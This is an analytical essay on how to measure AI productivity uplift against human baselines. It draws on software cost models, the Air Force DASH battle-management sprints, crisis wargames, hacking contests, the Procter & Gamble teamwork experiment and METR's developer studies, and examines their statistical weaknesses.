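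Bloated code therefore raises the apparent uplift. If an agent copies a routine into ten files where a careful programmer would write it once, the formula counts the extra lines as work humans would have had to do, even though a human organization would never have written them. The COCOMO II manual addresses a version of this problem by excluding code produced by a source-code generator and counting the instructions people gave the generator instead. Applied to an AI agent, that rule would measure a browser's size by its prompts, which doesn't help estimate the effort humans would have needed to build it.

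The formula's estimate of 79 person-months seems suspiciously high even for the compact browser. If embedding-shape worked three eight-hour days, that estimate would imply an uplift of about 500. The formula describes commercial projects with requirements, reviews, testing and documentation, but this was a prototype that only had to display some websites. A human team asked for the same prototype would also have skipped much of that work.

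### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team grew from three engineers to seven. They told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, what to build, and improved its tools and instructions when it got stuck. The repository reached about a million lines, and hundreds of employees used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

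Three engineers working for five months is 15 person-months, and seven working for the whole period would have been 35. If the estimate of a tenth refers to labor, the implied human baseline is 150 to 350 person-months. COCOMO II gives 5,850 person-months for the same number of lines, which is 17 to 39 times as much.

The engineers' estimate is more believable than the formula's. They knew the product and knew that the million lines included documentation, internal tools and the scripts that managed the repository. If only half of the lines were code that COCOMO II is meant to count, the formula's estimate would fall to about 2,730 person-months, still nearly eight times the upper end of the engineers' range. Much of the remaining gap may be code that a human team would have written more briefly or taken from public libraries. Lopopolo reports that the agents sometimes rewrote parts of these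 libraries because this took less effort than working around them. For a while, the engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code.

But their estimate also has weaknesses. OpenAI sells Codex, and nobody outside the team checked the figure. Lopopolo doesn't explain how it was calculated or say how large the imagined human team was. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warns that developers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, as its earlier study documented. It would have been better to ask several outside engineers, before the project began, to estimate the effort from the specification alone.

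Both baselines also fail to measure what an organization delivers to its users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI has a large effect on the amount of code written but a smaller one on software releases. They attribute the difference to the human steps in between, such as review, and estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Pricing code by the line would miss these differences because it treats every line as if it had reached a user.

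### What staffing records leave out

Outside software, researchers usually have cruder figures, such as the number of posts in a department or the number of employees per case handled. A post may represent less than a year of work, because it may be vacant or part-time, or its holder may be on leave or in training. ISBSG's figure for team size can also overstate labor, because it records the largest number of people on the project at any one time. A project that needed 20 people for two weeks and six for the other fifty appears as a team of 20, although its average was about 6.5. Using 20 instead of the average would about triple the ratio of human to AI-assisted headcount. Unpaid overtime distorts the baseline in the other direction, because leaving it out of the recorded hours makes the human staff look more productive than they were.

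Many employees also have more than one job to do. Most of the 1,966 people in the 2003 air center had duties besides fleeting targets, and a ministry's emergency unit may spend most of the year on inspections. If staff spend 40% of their time on the task in question, counting all of them makes the baseline 2.5 times as large as it should be. This can be hard to correct even with good timesheets, because some people are there in case something goes wrong. An AI-assisted team that did the unit's routine work with a tenth of the people might not have replaced the unit's reserve capacity.

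Companies also send ISBSG their data voluntarily, and get a free benchmark report in return. Those that measure function points are probably better managed than average, and few companies are eager to document a project they abandoned. Both tendencies would make human organizations look too productive and the uplift from AI too small. The contributors are also geographically concentrated, with the Netherlands, Spain and the United States accounting for almost 64% of the projects whose country of origin is known.

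Records from about 2023 onward are also flawed as a human baseline because many of the people in them already used AI. Google Cloud reports that 90% of respondents to the survey by DORA, its research program on software delivery, use AI at work. If AI had raised productivity in a set of recent projects by 20%, a researcher who used them as a human baseline would estimate a true doubling of productivity as a factor of only 1.67.

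Using only older records solves this but, as in the 2003 comparison, other technology has changed too. When Lavazza and colleagues split their data at 1996, productivity seemed to be lower in the later projects, so older programmers weren't necessarily slower. The software may have become more demanding, or different companies may have contributed data. Without knowing which, a researcher can't tell whether an old baseline makes AI look too good or too bad.

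### The case for using them anyway

Old records at least come from people who worked without AI, and the records of a project that finished in 2015 aren't missing work because developers declined to do it that way. Those conditions are becoming difficult to arrange in an experiment. METR's second study of developers, which began in August 2025 with 57 participants at $50 an hour, had severe selection effects because developers declined to do some of their work without AI. The speedup among the missing developers and tasks could be much higher than the one METR measured, so METR is redesigning the study.

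The statistics also take little effort to use, and they cover thousands of projects, whereas the comparison with the 2003 air center covers only one. A researcher can therefore report a range instead of a single figure and show how the result changes with the programming language or type of application. International standards define the main kinds of function points, so one person can check another's count.

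Cost models also have published error rates, unlike expert guesses. COCOMO II's developers reported that its estimates fell within 30% of the actual effort for 75% of the 161 projects used to calibrate it. An error of up to 30% in the estimated human effort would multiply an uplift estimate by between 0.7 and 1.3, which is tolerable when the claimed effect is tenfold. The figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because a formula fits the data behind it better than it fits new projects. More importantly, all 161 projects predate AI coding tools, so the error rate applies to programs whose length reflects human habits and is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on a program with a million machine-written lines.

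Function points should be less affected by this change. Frostburg State University's *Lecture 12 — AI Topic I*, a course text on software estimation, argues that because of AI, lines of code no longer track effort, but function points still measure scope, since an order-entry screen does the same thing for its user whoever wrote the code. On that view, the sounder way to estimate the human effort equivalent to an AI-written program is to have independent counters measure its working features in function points, then look up how long human teams took to build similar products of that size.

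This method has two remaining problems. A feature that only partly works may get the same count as one that fully works, so the researcher also has to compare defects per function point, which ISBSG collects for some projects. For enhancements, which make up three-quarters of the repository, the count reflects the size of the part of the program that changed, however small the change. An AI-assisted team that made many trivial edits to large features would get the same count as if it had rebuilt them.

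## Exercises and wargames: human planners as the comparison

In an exercise, people and AI can work on the same problem in the same week under the same rules. This provides a concurrent control, which old staff records and software repositories do not. The US Air Force ran three such exercises in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers built AI tools for battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force then compared the results with those of people working without the tools.

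Each sprint covered one kind of decision. The Air Force's model of command and control contains 52 kinds, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. DASH-1, in April, covered which actions were possible against a given object, and DASH-2, in July, covered choosing the best available weapon for a target. DASH-3, in September, covered courses of action, which are plans that add routes, timing, refueling and supporting aircraft. Six companies and one military software team built tools for each of the last two sprints.

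In DASH-2, the tools made about as many errors as the battle managers did. But the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read, so the quality of the few options at the top of the list matters more than the total. The Air Force gave no separate figure for the quality of those top options.

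DASH-3 also showed a large difference in quality. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

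### The best tool against the average planner

Software alone produced usable plans about twice as often as people alone (97% against 48%), but this ratio is not quite uplift because neither figure measures people using the software. A crew using the tool might score below 97% if it overruled good plans, or above 97% if it caught bad ones. The larger problem is that 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while 48% appears to be the average for all the human planners.

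The Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores. Suppose the seven tools scored 97, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30%, an average of 61%, and human crews averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of seven crews would then score about 68%.

| Comparison | AI | Human | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool, average crew | 97% | 48% | 2.02 |
| Best tool, best of seven crews | 97% | 68% | 1.42 |
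| Average tool, average crew | 61% | 48% | 1.27 |

Picking the top-scoring tool also inflates the result, because its score may be partly luck. If all seven tools had a true success rate of 48%, the same as the crews, and graders scored 20 plans from each, the top tool would still score about 63% on average, an apparent uplift of 1.3. Luck on this scale can't explain a score of 97%, but it could explain much of a smaller advantage.

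The Air Force had a good reason to look at the best tool, since it wants to know what to buy. A fair way to do this is to choose the best tool on one set of problems and report its score on another. The "up to 90% faster" figure is also a maximum, so the same applies to it.

### Who the planners were

The human score of 48% came from people working on problems outside their training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the program, told reporters that the designers had deliberately given operators unfamiliar problems involving several military services and one hour to solve them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* mentions an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people often forgot or misremembered the contents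 under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts so that its software could use them.

Planners who knew the material might have done much better. If they had produced valid plans 80% of the time, the best tool's advantage would have been a factor of 1.21 instead of 2.02. Ohlund argues that future wars will require this kind of planning across services, so an unfamiliar problem may be realistic. But in a real headquarters the airman could have asked an electronic warfare officer. The 48% is a reasonable estimate of how often an isolated crew can produce a valid plan in an hour, but it is probably too low for the organization around that crew.

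### What the Air Force did not publish

The official accounts omit the number of operators and plans, the rules for calling a plan valid, the variation between teams, and whether graders knew which plans came from software. Without the number of plans, nobody can tell how precise the 48% is. If graders had scored 36 human plans, the 95% confidence interval would be about 32% to 64%, and the best tool's advantage would range from 3.0 times down to 1.5 times. If several plans came from the same crew, the interval would be wider.

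The timing is unclear too. In DASH-2, one battle manager said the whole process took about ten minutes without AI, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Ten seconds would be 60 times as fast, but Ohlund reported a 16-fold gain, which implies about 38 seconds. The longer interval may include the operator's time reading the recommendations, but the published accounts don't define it.

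In DASH-1, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it, as described in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the sevenfold gain in speed may therefore have come from practice. If practice alone made the staff 1.5 times as fast, AI would account for a factor of about 4.7. Having half the crews use AI first would separate the two effects. Those crews would appear only 3.1 times as fast with AI, because practice would favor their run without it, and the geometric mean of 7 and 3.1 is about 4.7.

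The same difficulty affects the follow-up of May 2026, which combined the tools for all three decisions. A captain said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour "a week ago", and that with the tool they could now complete five or six in that time. Henley also reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software based on their comments. By the second week the crew knew the task better and were using a tool that had been adjusted to suit them.

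None of these results gives a headcount ratio. The sprints measured small parts of a staff's work, and speeding up one part may save little time overall. If the 13 battle-management decisions all took the same time and were made one after another, cutting the time for one of them by 90% would shorten the process by only about 7%.

### Crisis games played by people and language models

A researcher who can't stage an exercise can give AI systems a game that people have already played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who played a crisis game in 48 teams. In the game, Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the players advised the US president as a National Security Council would.

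The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and teams had to respond to China, which either escalated or kept to the status quo. The researchers then ran the same game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the main comparison, each model simulated a discussion among six players before choosing, and the researchers ran 80 games for each configuration.

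For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Finding no significant difference is weaker than finding agreement, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a test would usually miss a gap of less than about 18 percentage points on an action that half the teams chose. A larger sample of experts would probably have reduced all three counts.

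The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

These results cannot show whether AI made better decisions, because the designers built the game to have no best action. A model that copied the experts perfectly would have their strengths and mistakes. To use such a game as a baseline for uplift, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as independent grades for each team's reasoning.

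*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. The human data came from student groups in four crisis simulations at American universities. The six models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so a random choice would match the students 17 to 33% of the time, which is about the same as the second-round agreement.

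That doesn't necessarily make the models poor strategists. One group of students played each country or organization, and nobody knows how often a second group would have made the same choices. If two student groups agreed only half the time, a model that agreed 54% of the time would be as close to the first group as other people are. The 48 expert teams are more useful here because they show how much human teams differ. *Artificial Instinct*, by Jaffer and Jones (2024), put a human committee and GPT-4 through the same Taiwan crisis at the same time, with one team on each side.

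A researcher without 2,000 planners could simulate them with language models, but the expert game gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices. A simulated headquarters of this kind would lack the disputes and differences in expertise that make a large organization both slow and useful. The game used 2024 models, and newer ones may simulate people better, but researchers would have to check them against real teams before using them as a baseline.

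In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more generally that games between language models produce data about language models. They were responding to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises without human players.

### Hacking competitions

Public hacking competitions have many human teams and an objective score, which most wargames lack. In a capture-the-flag contest, each puzzle hides a string of text, and a team solves the puzzle by submitting that string, so no umpire has to judge the answer. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, a Palisade Research report by Petrov and Volkov (2025), describes two such contests in March 2025 that admitted AI agents.

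The first competition had 20 puzzles and 403 registered teams. The best agent solved 19 and came 20th. The second competition, with a wider range of puzzles, had 8,129 registered human teams. The best agent solved 20 of 62 and came 859th. Many registered teams solved nothing, so the agent's percentile depends on whether they count as competitors.

| Contest | Best agent's rank | Among all registered teams | Among teams that solved at least one puzzle |
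|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20th | top 5% of 403 | top 13% of 158 |
| Second | 859th | top 11% of 8,129 | top 22% of 3,994 |

Some of the teams with no solutions may have tried and failed, while others may never have logged in. The AI looks better if teams that never logged in are counted as beaten opponents, and worse if teams that tried and failed are left out. Records of when each team opened its first puzzle could distinguish the two groups.

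A government cyber unit would presumably recruit from the strongest players, so neither column is the right comparison for it. In the second contest, the best agent finished hundreds of places below the top 1% of registered teams, or about 81 teams. The same result supports both the claim that AI beat about nine in ten human teams and the claim that it was nowhere near a professional standard.

The report also shows how much selecting the best of several agents can matter. The four agents in the second contest ranked 859th, 2,496th, 2,953rd and 3,199th. The best was in the top 11% of registered teams, but their median rank, about 2,725th, was in the top 34%. Palisade's own three agents did badly partly because their software couldn't handle the roughly two-thirds of puzzles that required contact with another machine. Petrov and Volkov wanted to find out how much skilled developers could get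 from AI, so the best agent is the right one to report, but it is a poor guide to what a typical user would get.

In the first contest, the ranking depended heavily on speed. Four agents each solved 19 puzzles but came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, because faster teams win ties. The organizers also chose puzzle types that were easy for agents to attempt and set the difficulty so that an earlier agent could solve about half. This made the contest practical to run, but the agents did so well that the results barely distinguished the best agents from the best people.

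Petrov and Volkov also estimated that AI could solve puzzles that take a median participant about an hour. The organizers measured human time from when a participant first opened a puzzle until they gave the correct answer. This measure understates human effort by leaving out people who gave up, and overstates it by including time participants spent sleeping or working on something else. The estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude when the researchers varied which human teams counted as experts.

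The comparison omits some human labor on the AI side. The developers of the winning agent spent about 500 hours designing it, while another entrant spent 17 hours and solved the same 19 puzzles. Petrov and Volkov describe the agents in the first contest as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), written by the winner's developers, describes a mostly autonomous setup with minimal human supervision.

These contests compare AI with people, so measuring uplift also requires a group of people who use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest that gave its participants an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same puzzles. The contest had no unassisted participants, so the results can be used to compare assisted people with AI alone, but not to measure how much the assistant helped.

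Contest logs could provide a rough large-organization baseline. A researcher could draw 20 human teams at random, count every puzzle that at least one of them solved, and treat the total as the work of one organization. If each team had an independent 10% chance of solving a certain puzzle, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 solved it. Real teams tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the gain would be smaller, but the researcher could measure how much smaller from the logs. This method doesn't account for the effort of coordinating 20 teams or the benefit of sharing partial solutions.

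### From a game to an organization

Games can make an organization's work look worse and faster than it really is. The DASH-3 planners had an hour and no specialists to call, which probably lowered the share of valid plans. They also didn't have to wait two days for an ally to approve a flight path. A real staff might therefore produce better plans but take far longer than 19 minutes. Designers could make the estimate of quality more accurate by giving crews a telephone line to outside experts and adding the experts' hours to the headcount.

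In most wargames, a control group called the white cell decides what happens after each move, so its rulings affect the scores. DASH-3's simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays by hand. If one crew gets a closure at a worse moment than another, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Umpires may also prefer a fluent machine-written plan, or reject an unusual one that would have worked. Fixing the events in advance and hiding who wrote each plan would help, though hiding authorship is difficult when one side answers in seconds.

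The players in Las Vegas know that a bad plan will kill nobody, so they may take risks they would avoid in a war, or put in less effort. Panda and Reddie note, from anecdotal evidence, that people in wargames overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. But officers whose superiors are watching may be unusually careful. The effect on a baseline probably depends on the task, and repeating the same game more times would not reveal it.

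Old exercise records are also difficult to use because many come from games meant to teach. An instructor may give a struggling team a hint or add a crisis when a strong team is doing too well, which narrows the gap between teams and makes the scores less informative. Other games test something else. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defense attachés played against an AI to see whether it could be a credible opponent. The paper explicitly rules out treating the game as an evaluation of NATO decision-making.

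Large online records need cleaning for similar reasons. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which uses two reasoning games with thousands of human scores, plans to keep only each player's first attempt and to remove trial runs and obvious anomalies. People who replay a puzzle until they solve it would otherwise raise the human baseline.

### The case for exercise data

Researchers can rerun a game with a larger or smaller staff, which is a great advantage over studying a real operation such as the 2003 invasion. The Air Force could give the same DASH problems to crews of five, 20 and 80 people and see how the number of valid plans grows. It could also keep the human results and compare each new AI system with them, without recruiting a new group each time. The scenario would have to stay secret, since a model might otherwise have seen the problems and their solutions in training.

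A computer simulation can make the rulings repeatable as well. In a typical wargame that uses one, an analyst writes a concept of operations, codes it into the simulation and examines the outcome. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) had a language model do the analyst's job in a simulation program that the US military commonly uses. Such a simulation could test human and AI plans under the same rules, without an umpire's preferences, although any errors in it would affect the results for both.

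Games also leave better records than most organizations do. The crisis-game researchers released their code and data, except for information that would identify the players, and Palisade released the performance data from its first contest. Outsiders can recalculate those results with a different percentile or a different definition of agreement, which they can't do for the Maven exercises. The Air Force could release similar data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that at a later DASH event, software measured both the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools in real time, but it doesn't include the figures.

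## Small randomized teams: the Procter & Gamble experiment

The Air Force sprints did not show how many planners a tool could replace. An experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer-goods company, comes closer to answering that question, though on a very small scale, because it compared one person using AI with two people working without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Organization Science*, describes the experiment, which the researchers ran between May and July 2024.

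Researchers randomly assigned 791 Procter & Gamble (P&G) employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, since P&G usually starts new products with very small teams of this kind. Everyone spent one day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. Each individual or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. People with AI also got an hour of training in prompting it.

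Experts then scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them or under which condition. On average, more than three experts scored each proposal. The 2025 working paper on the same experiment reports 776 participants, the number who also completed the surveys.

| Condition | Proposals | Gain in quality over individuals without AI, in standard deviations (standard error) | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
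|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | 0.245 (0.120) | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 155 | 0.373 (0.106) | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.392 (0.122) | 15.0% |

These effects are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.245 standard deviations means the average pair's proposal would beat about 60% of those by individuals without AI. The average proposal by an individual with AI would beat about 65% of them.

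### What "matched" means

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that individuals with AI matched two-person teams without it. The individuals scored 0.128 standard deviations higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.35. One person with AI may be clearly better than a pair without it, or may fall short by a bit more than a third of the pair's estimated advantage over one person without AI. To show that the two are equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

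The pair without AI is also a weak baseline. The 95% interval for its advantage over an individual starts just above zero, while the interval for the individual's gain from AI runs from about 0.17 to 0.58. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that AI helped people working alone than that a teammate helped them.

Still, one person with AI did about as well, on average, as two people without it in the same working day. This headcount ratio of about 2 is the only one observed in the experiment.

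The match is less clear among the best proposals, which P&G cared about most. Individuals with AI reached the top 10% slightly less often than pairs without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pairs with AI reached it about twice as often as individuals with AI (p = 0.061). That gap may only reflect the number of people involved. Two people working separately with AI would have had a 14.8% chance of at least one of them reaching the top 10%, almost the same as the 15.0% for a pair with AI.

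Individuals with AI wrote proposals averaging 886 words, compared with 381 for individuals without it. This difference could have distorted the scores, because the experts may have guessed which proposals used AI or rewarded the extra detail. It is less of a concern because Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and quality among people without AI, and because AI users' five initial ideas were already better. But probably few people without AI wrote as many as 886 words, so the finding about length may not apply to proposals that long.

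The other concern is that about 80% of the individuals in the control group had access to ChatGPT at work. Anyone who secretly used it during the experiment would have reduced the measured benefit of AI. The large gap in length between the two groups' solutions suggests that few did.

### Why the result gives no large headcount

The study tested no human team larger than two, so it did not establish how many unassisted people would match one person with AI. If each doubling of team size added another 0.245 standard deviations, one person with AI would match 2^(0.373/0.245), or about 2.9 people. This calculation only illustrates what happens when quality rises slowly with team size.

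The answer changes wildly within the 95% interval for the pair's advantage, which runs from 0.0098 to 0.480.

| Assumed gain from each doubling | Unassisted people equal to one person with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.480 (top of the interval) | 1.7 |
| 0.245 (the estimate) | 2.9 |
| 0.100 | 13 |
| 0.050 | 176 |
| 0.0098 (bottom of the interval) | about 290 billion |

The last figure is more than 30 times the world's population. It comes from dividing by a number close to zero and then using the result as an exponent. The table also fixes the gain from AI at 0.373, and allowing for the uncertainty in that number would widen the range further.

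For one subgroup, even the point estimates give an absurd result. Among employees for whom product development was not a core job, pairs without AI scored only 0.023 standard deviations above individuals without AI, while individuals with AI scored 0.324 above them. By the same formula, one of these employees with AI would equal about 17,000 without it. More likely, a second person helps little when neither knows the work. Pairs with one experienced member did as well as pairs with two, so having someone with the right knowledge seems to have mattered more than the number of people.

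There is also no reason to think that every doubling of team size adds the same amount. If each added only a third as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at 0.3675, and no human team of any size would match one person with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that returns diminish as teammates join, but note that the differences between successive steps are not statistically significant. Testing larger teams would help, and crisis-mapping researchers have tested teams of up to 32 people.

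To narrow the interval for the pair's advantage to ±0.05, a larger version of the trial would need about 22 times as many individuals and pairs without AI. That is roughly 8,500 people, more than the 7,000 or so research and development professionals P&G has worldwide. Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the cost of one workshop day for about 800 professionals at more than $1 million, so a day for 8,500 would cost more than $10 million. Even then, the answer would range from 2.4 to 3.8 people, and only if the assumption about doublings were correct.

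A real company would also be unlikely to put a thousand people on a single proposal, since it could have them write hundreds and develop the best one. If scores follow a bell curve and a judge always picks the top proposal, the better of two people's separate proposals would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which is a larger gain than AI gave one person. The best of 100 would average 2.5 above it. But real judges make mistakes. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas only about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

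People with AI could enter such a contest too, so a fair comparison would let both sides submit many proposals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals resembled one another more closely, so the AI side might gain less from the extra entries.

### What a pair lacks

The P&G pairs worked together for a day, mostly as strangers. No manager had to approve their idea, and no other department had to act on it. In a large company, a proposal for a new package might go to engineers, lawyers, factory planners and the finance department. Each knows things that a pair doesn't, and each can delay or stop the project.

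The pairs had little shared memory either. Their members averaged ten years at the company, so they surely remembered past products, but they hadn't learned whose estimates to trust or how to divide the work.

These gaps distort the baseline in both directions. The lack of specialists and shared experience probably made the pairs' proposals worse than an organization's would have been. But the pairs avoided much of the difficulty of working together. P&G's executives complained that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet, whereas the researchers connected partners only after both had shown up.

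Handovers can also change how much AI helps. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The gains in coding didn't fully carry through to software output, as Demirer and colleagues also found. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. A pair that hands its proposal to a grader at the end of the day doesn't face these delays or returned changes, so scaling up its gain would overstate how much the same AI helps a firm whose reviewers are already busy.

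### Developers who won't work without AI

P&G found 384 people to work without AI for a day in 2024. Recruiting a similar group has since become harder, at least among software developers. The best evidence for this is METR's February 2026 account of its second developer study.

In both of METR's studies, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The first study, with 16 developers in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, found weak evidence that AI made tasks faster.

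| Group in the second study | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes these figures probably understate how much AI helped, since the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. Even among the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

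One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose such tasks made up 30% of the time a developer's work would take without AI, and AI saved 6% of the time on everything else. The developer's total time would fall by 31%, but a study that measured only the submitted tasks would report 6%. The 30% is an assumption, since METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks but didn't measure how much work they withheld.

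An outside reanalysis makes a smaller adjustment. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable cases in the data. TFD warns that this is not a true correction, because nobody has data on the missing work. If the withheld tasks were like the 20-hour example, they would be so unlike the sampled tasks that the adjustment would be far too small.

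The P&G design avoided much of this. The researchers chose the type of task, and participants didn't know that other people were working under different conditions, so nobody could hold back work they wanted to do with AI. This design would be harder to repeat now, because people who use AI every day would notice at once that they had to do without it, and some would leave.

Those who stay may also be out of practice. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on measuring people who work with AI, argues that engineers who depend on language models would now be significantly slower without them than engineers were before such models existed. It gives the hypothetical example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and takes 20 today without AI. A slowdown of that size would inflate an uplift estimate by a factor of 2.5 if the aim were to compare AI users with the workforce of 2020. This error is in the opposite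 direction from the one in METR's study, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

### Studies without an AI-free group

METR has since run a pilot in which every participant had AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

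Everyone worked on the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI best, and everyone could use AI. But the 1.8 figure compares the newer model with the older one. To get the uplift over people without AI, a researcher would have to multiply it by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, and measuring that uplift requires a group working without AI. Multiplying several such comparisons also compounds their errors. If three estimates were each 10% too high, their product would be 33% too high.

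Other researchers lack a comparison group working without AI, so they estimate how it would have performed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides an estimate of how long tasks would have taken without AI by an estimate of the time people spent on them with it. Epoch AI, a research group, asked language models to judge how long software work would have taken an engineer without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

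METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how large that problem can be. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, so the engineer makes four a day instead of 0.8. The speedup is 67% on the old workload but appears to be 200% on the new one, which would take 24 hours by hand. If documents and code changes are equally valuable and each is worth more alongside the other, the true gain in value is 124%. A baseline built from AI users' current output therefore tends to overstate uplift, while one built from an old task list tends to understate it.

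Asking people directly is even cheaper. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them, which is close to asking for a headcount ratio. METR expected higher answers to this question than to one about how many months the same work would take one person, because several people have to coordinate. It found no clear evidence that the answers were higher, so respondents may have ignored the effort of coordination.

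The median answers to METR's three questions about the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even these may be too high, because developers in the first METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

### Keeping AI-free work for later

The P&G experiment shows why data on unassisted work are worth preserving. Its estimate of the gain from AI is already out of date, because GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the gain it measured from adding a second person doesn't depend on any model and would now be harder to measure again.

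Researchers should keep participants' work as well as the scores. P&G has 269 proposals from people without AI. If the company gave the same problems to employees using a current model, new experts could grade the old and new proposals together without knowing which were which. The employees and the market would have changed since 2024, but the task and the grading would be the same. Like exercise scenarios, the old proposals would have to stay private.

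Studies of whole firms face a similar deadline. Chen and Stratton's method relies on firms adopting AI at different times, so that researchers can use those yet to adopt it to estimate what would have happened without it. Once every firm uses AI, researchers will have only pre-adoption records for comparison. Firms that have not yet adopted AI could save detailed logs now, including who worked on each task, for how long and with which tools.

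For new trials, METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay. Either could bring back some of the people who now refuse, though pay can't restore skills they have lost. People who are out of practice are the right baseline for predicting what would happen if a company lost its AI tools tomorrow, but not for estimating how many employees the same work would have taken in 2020.

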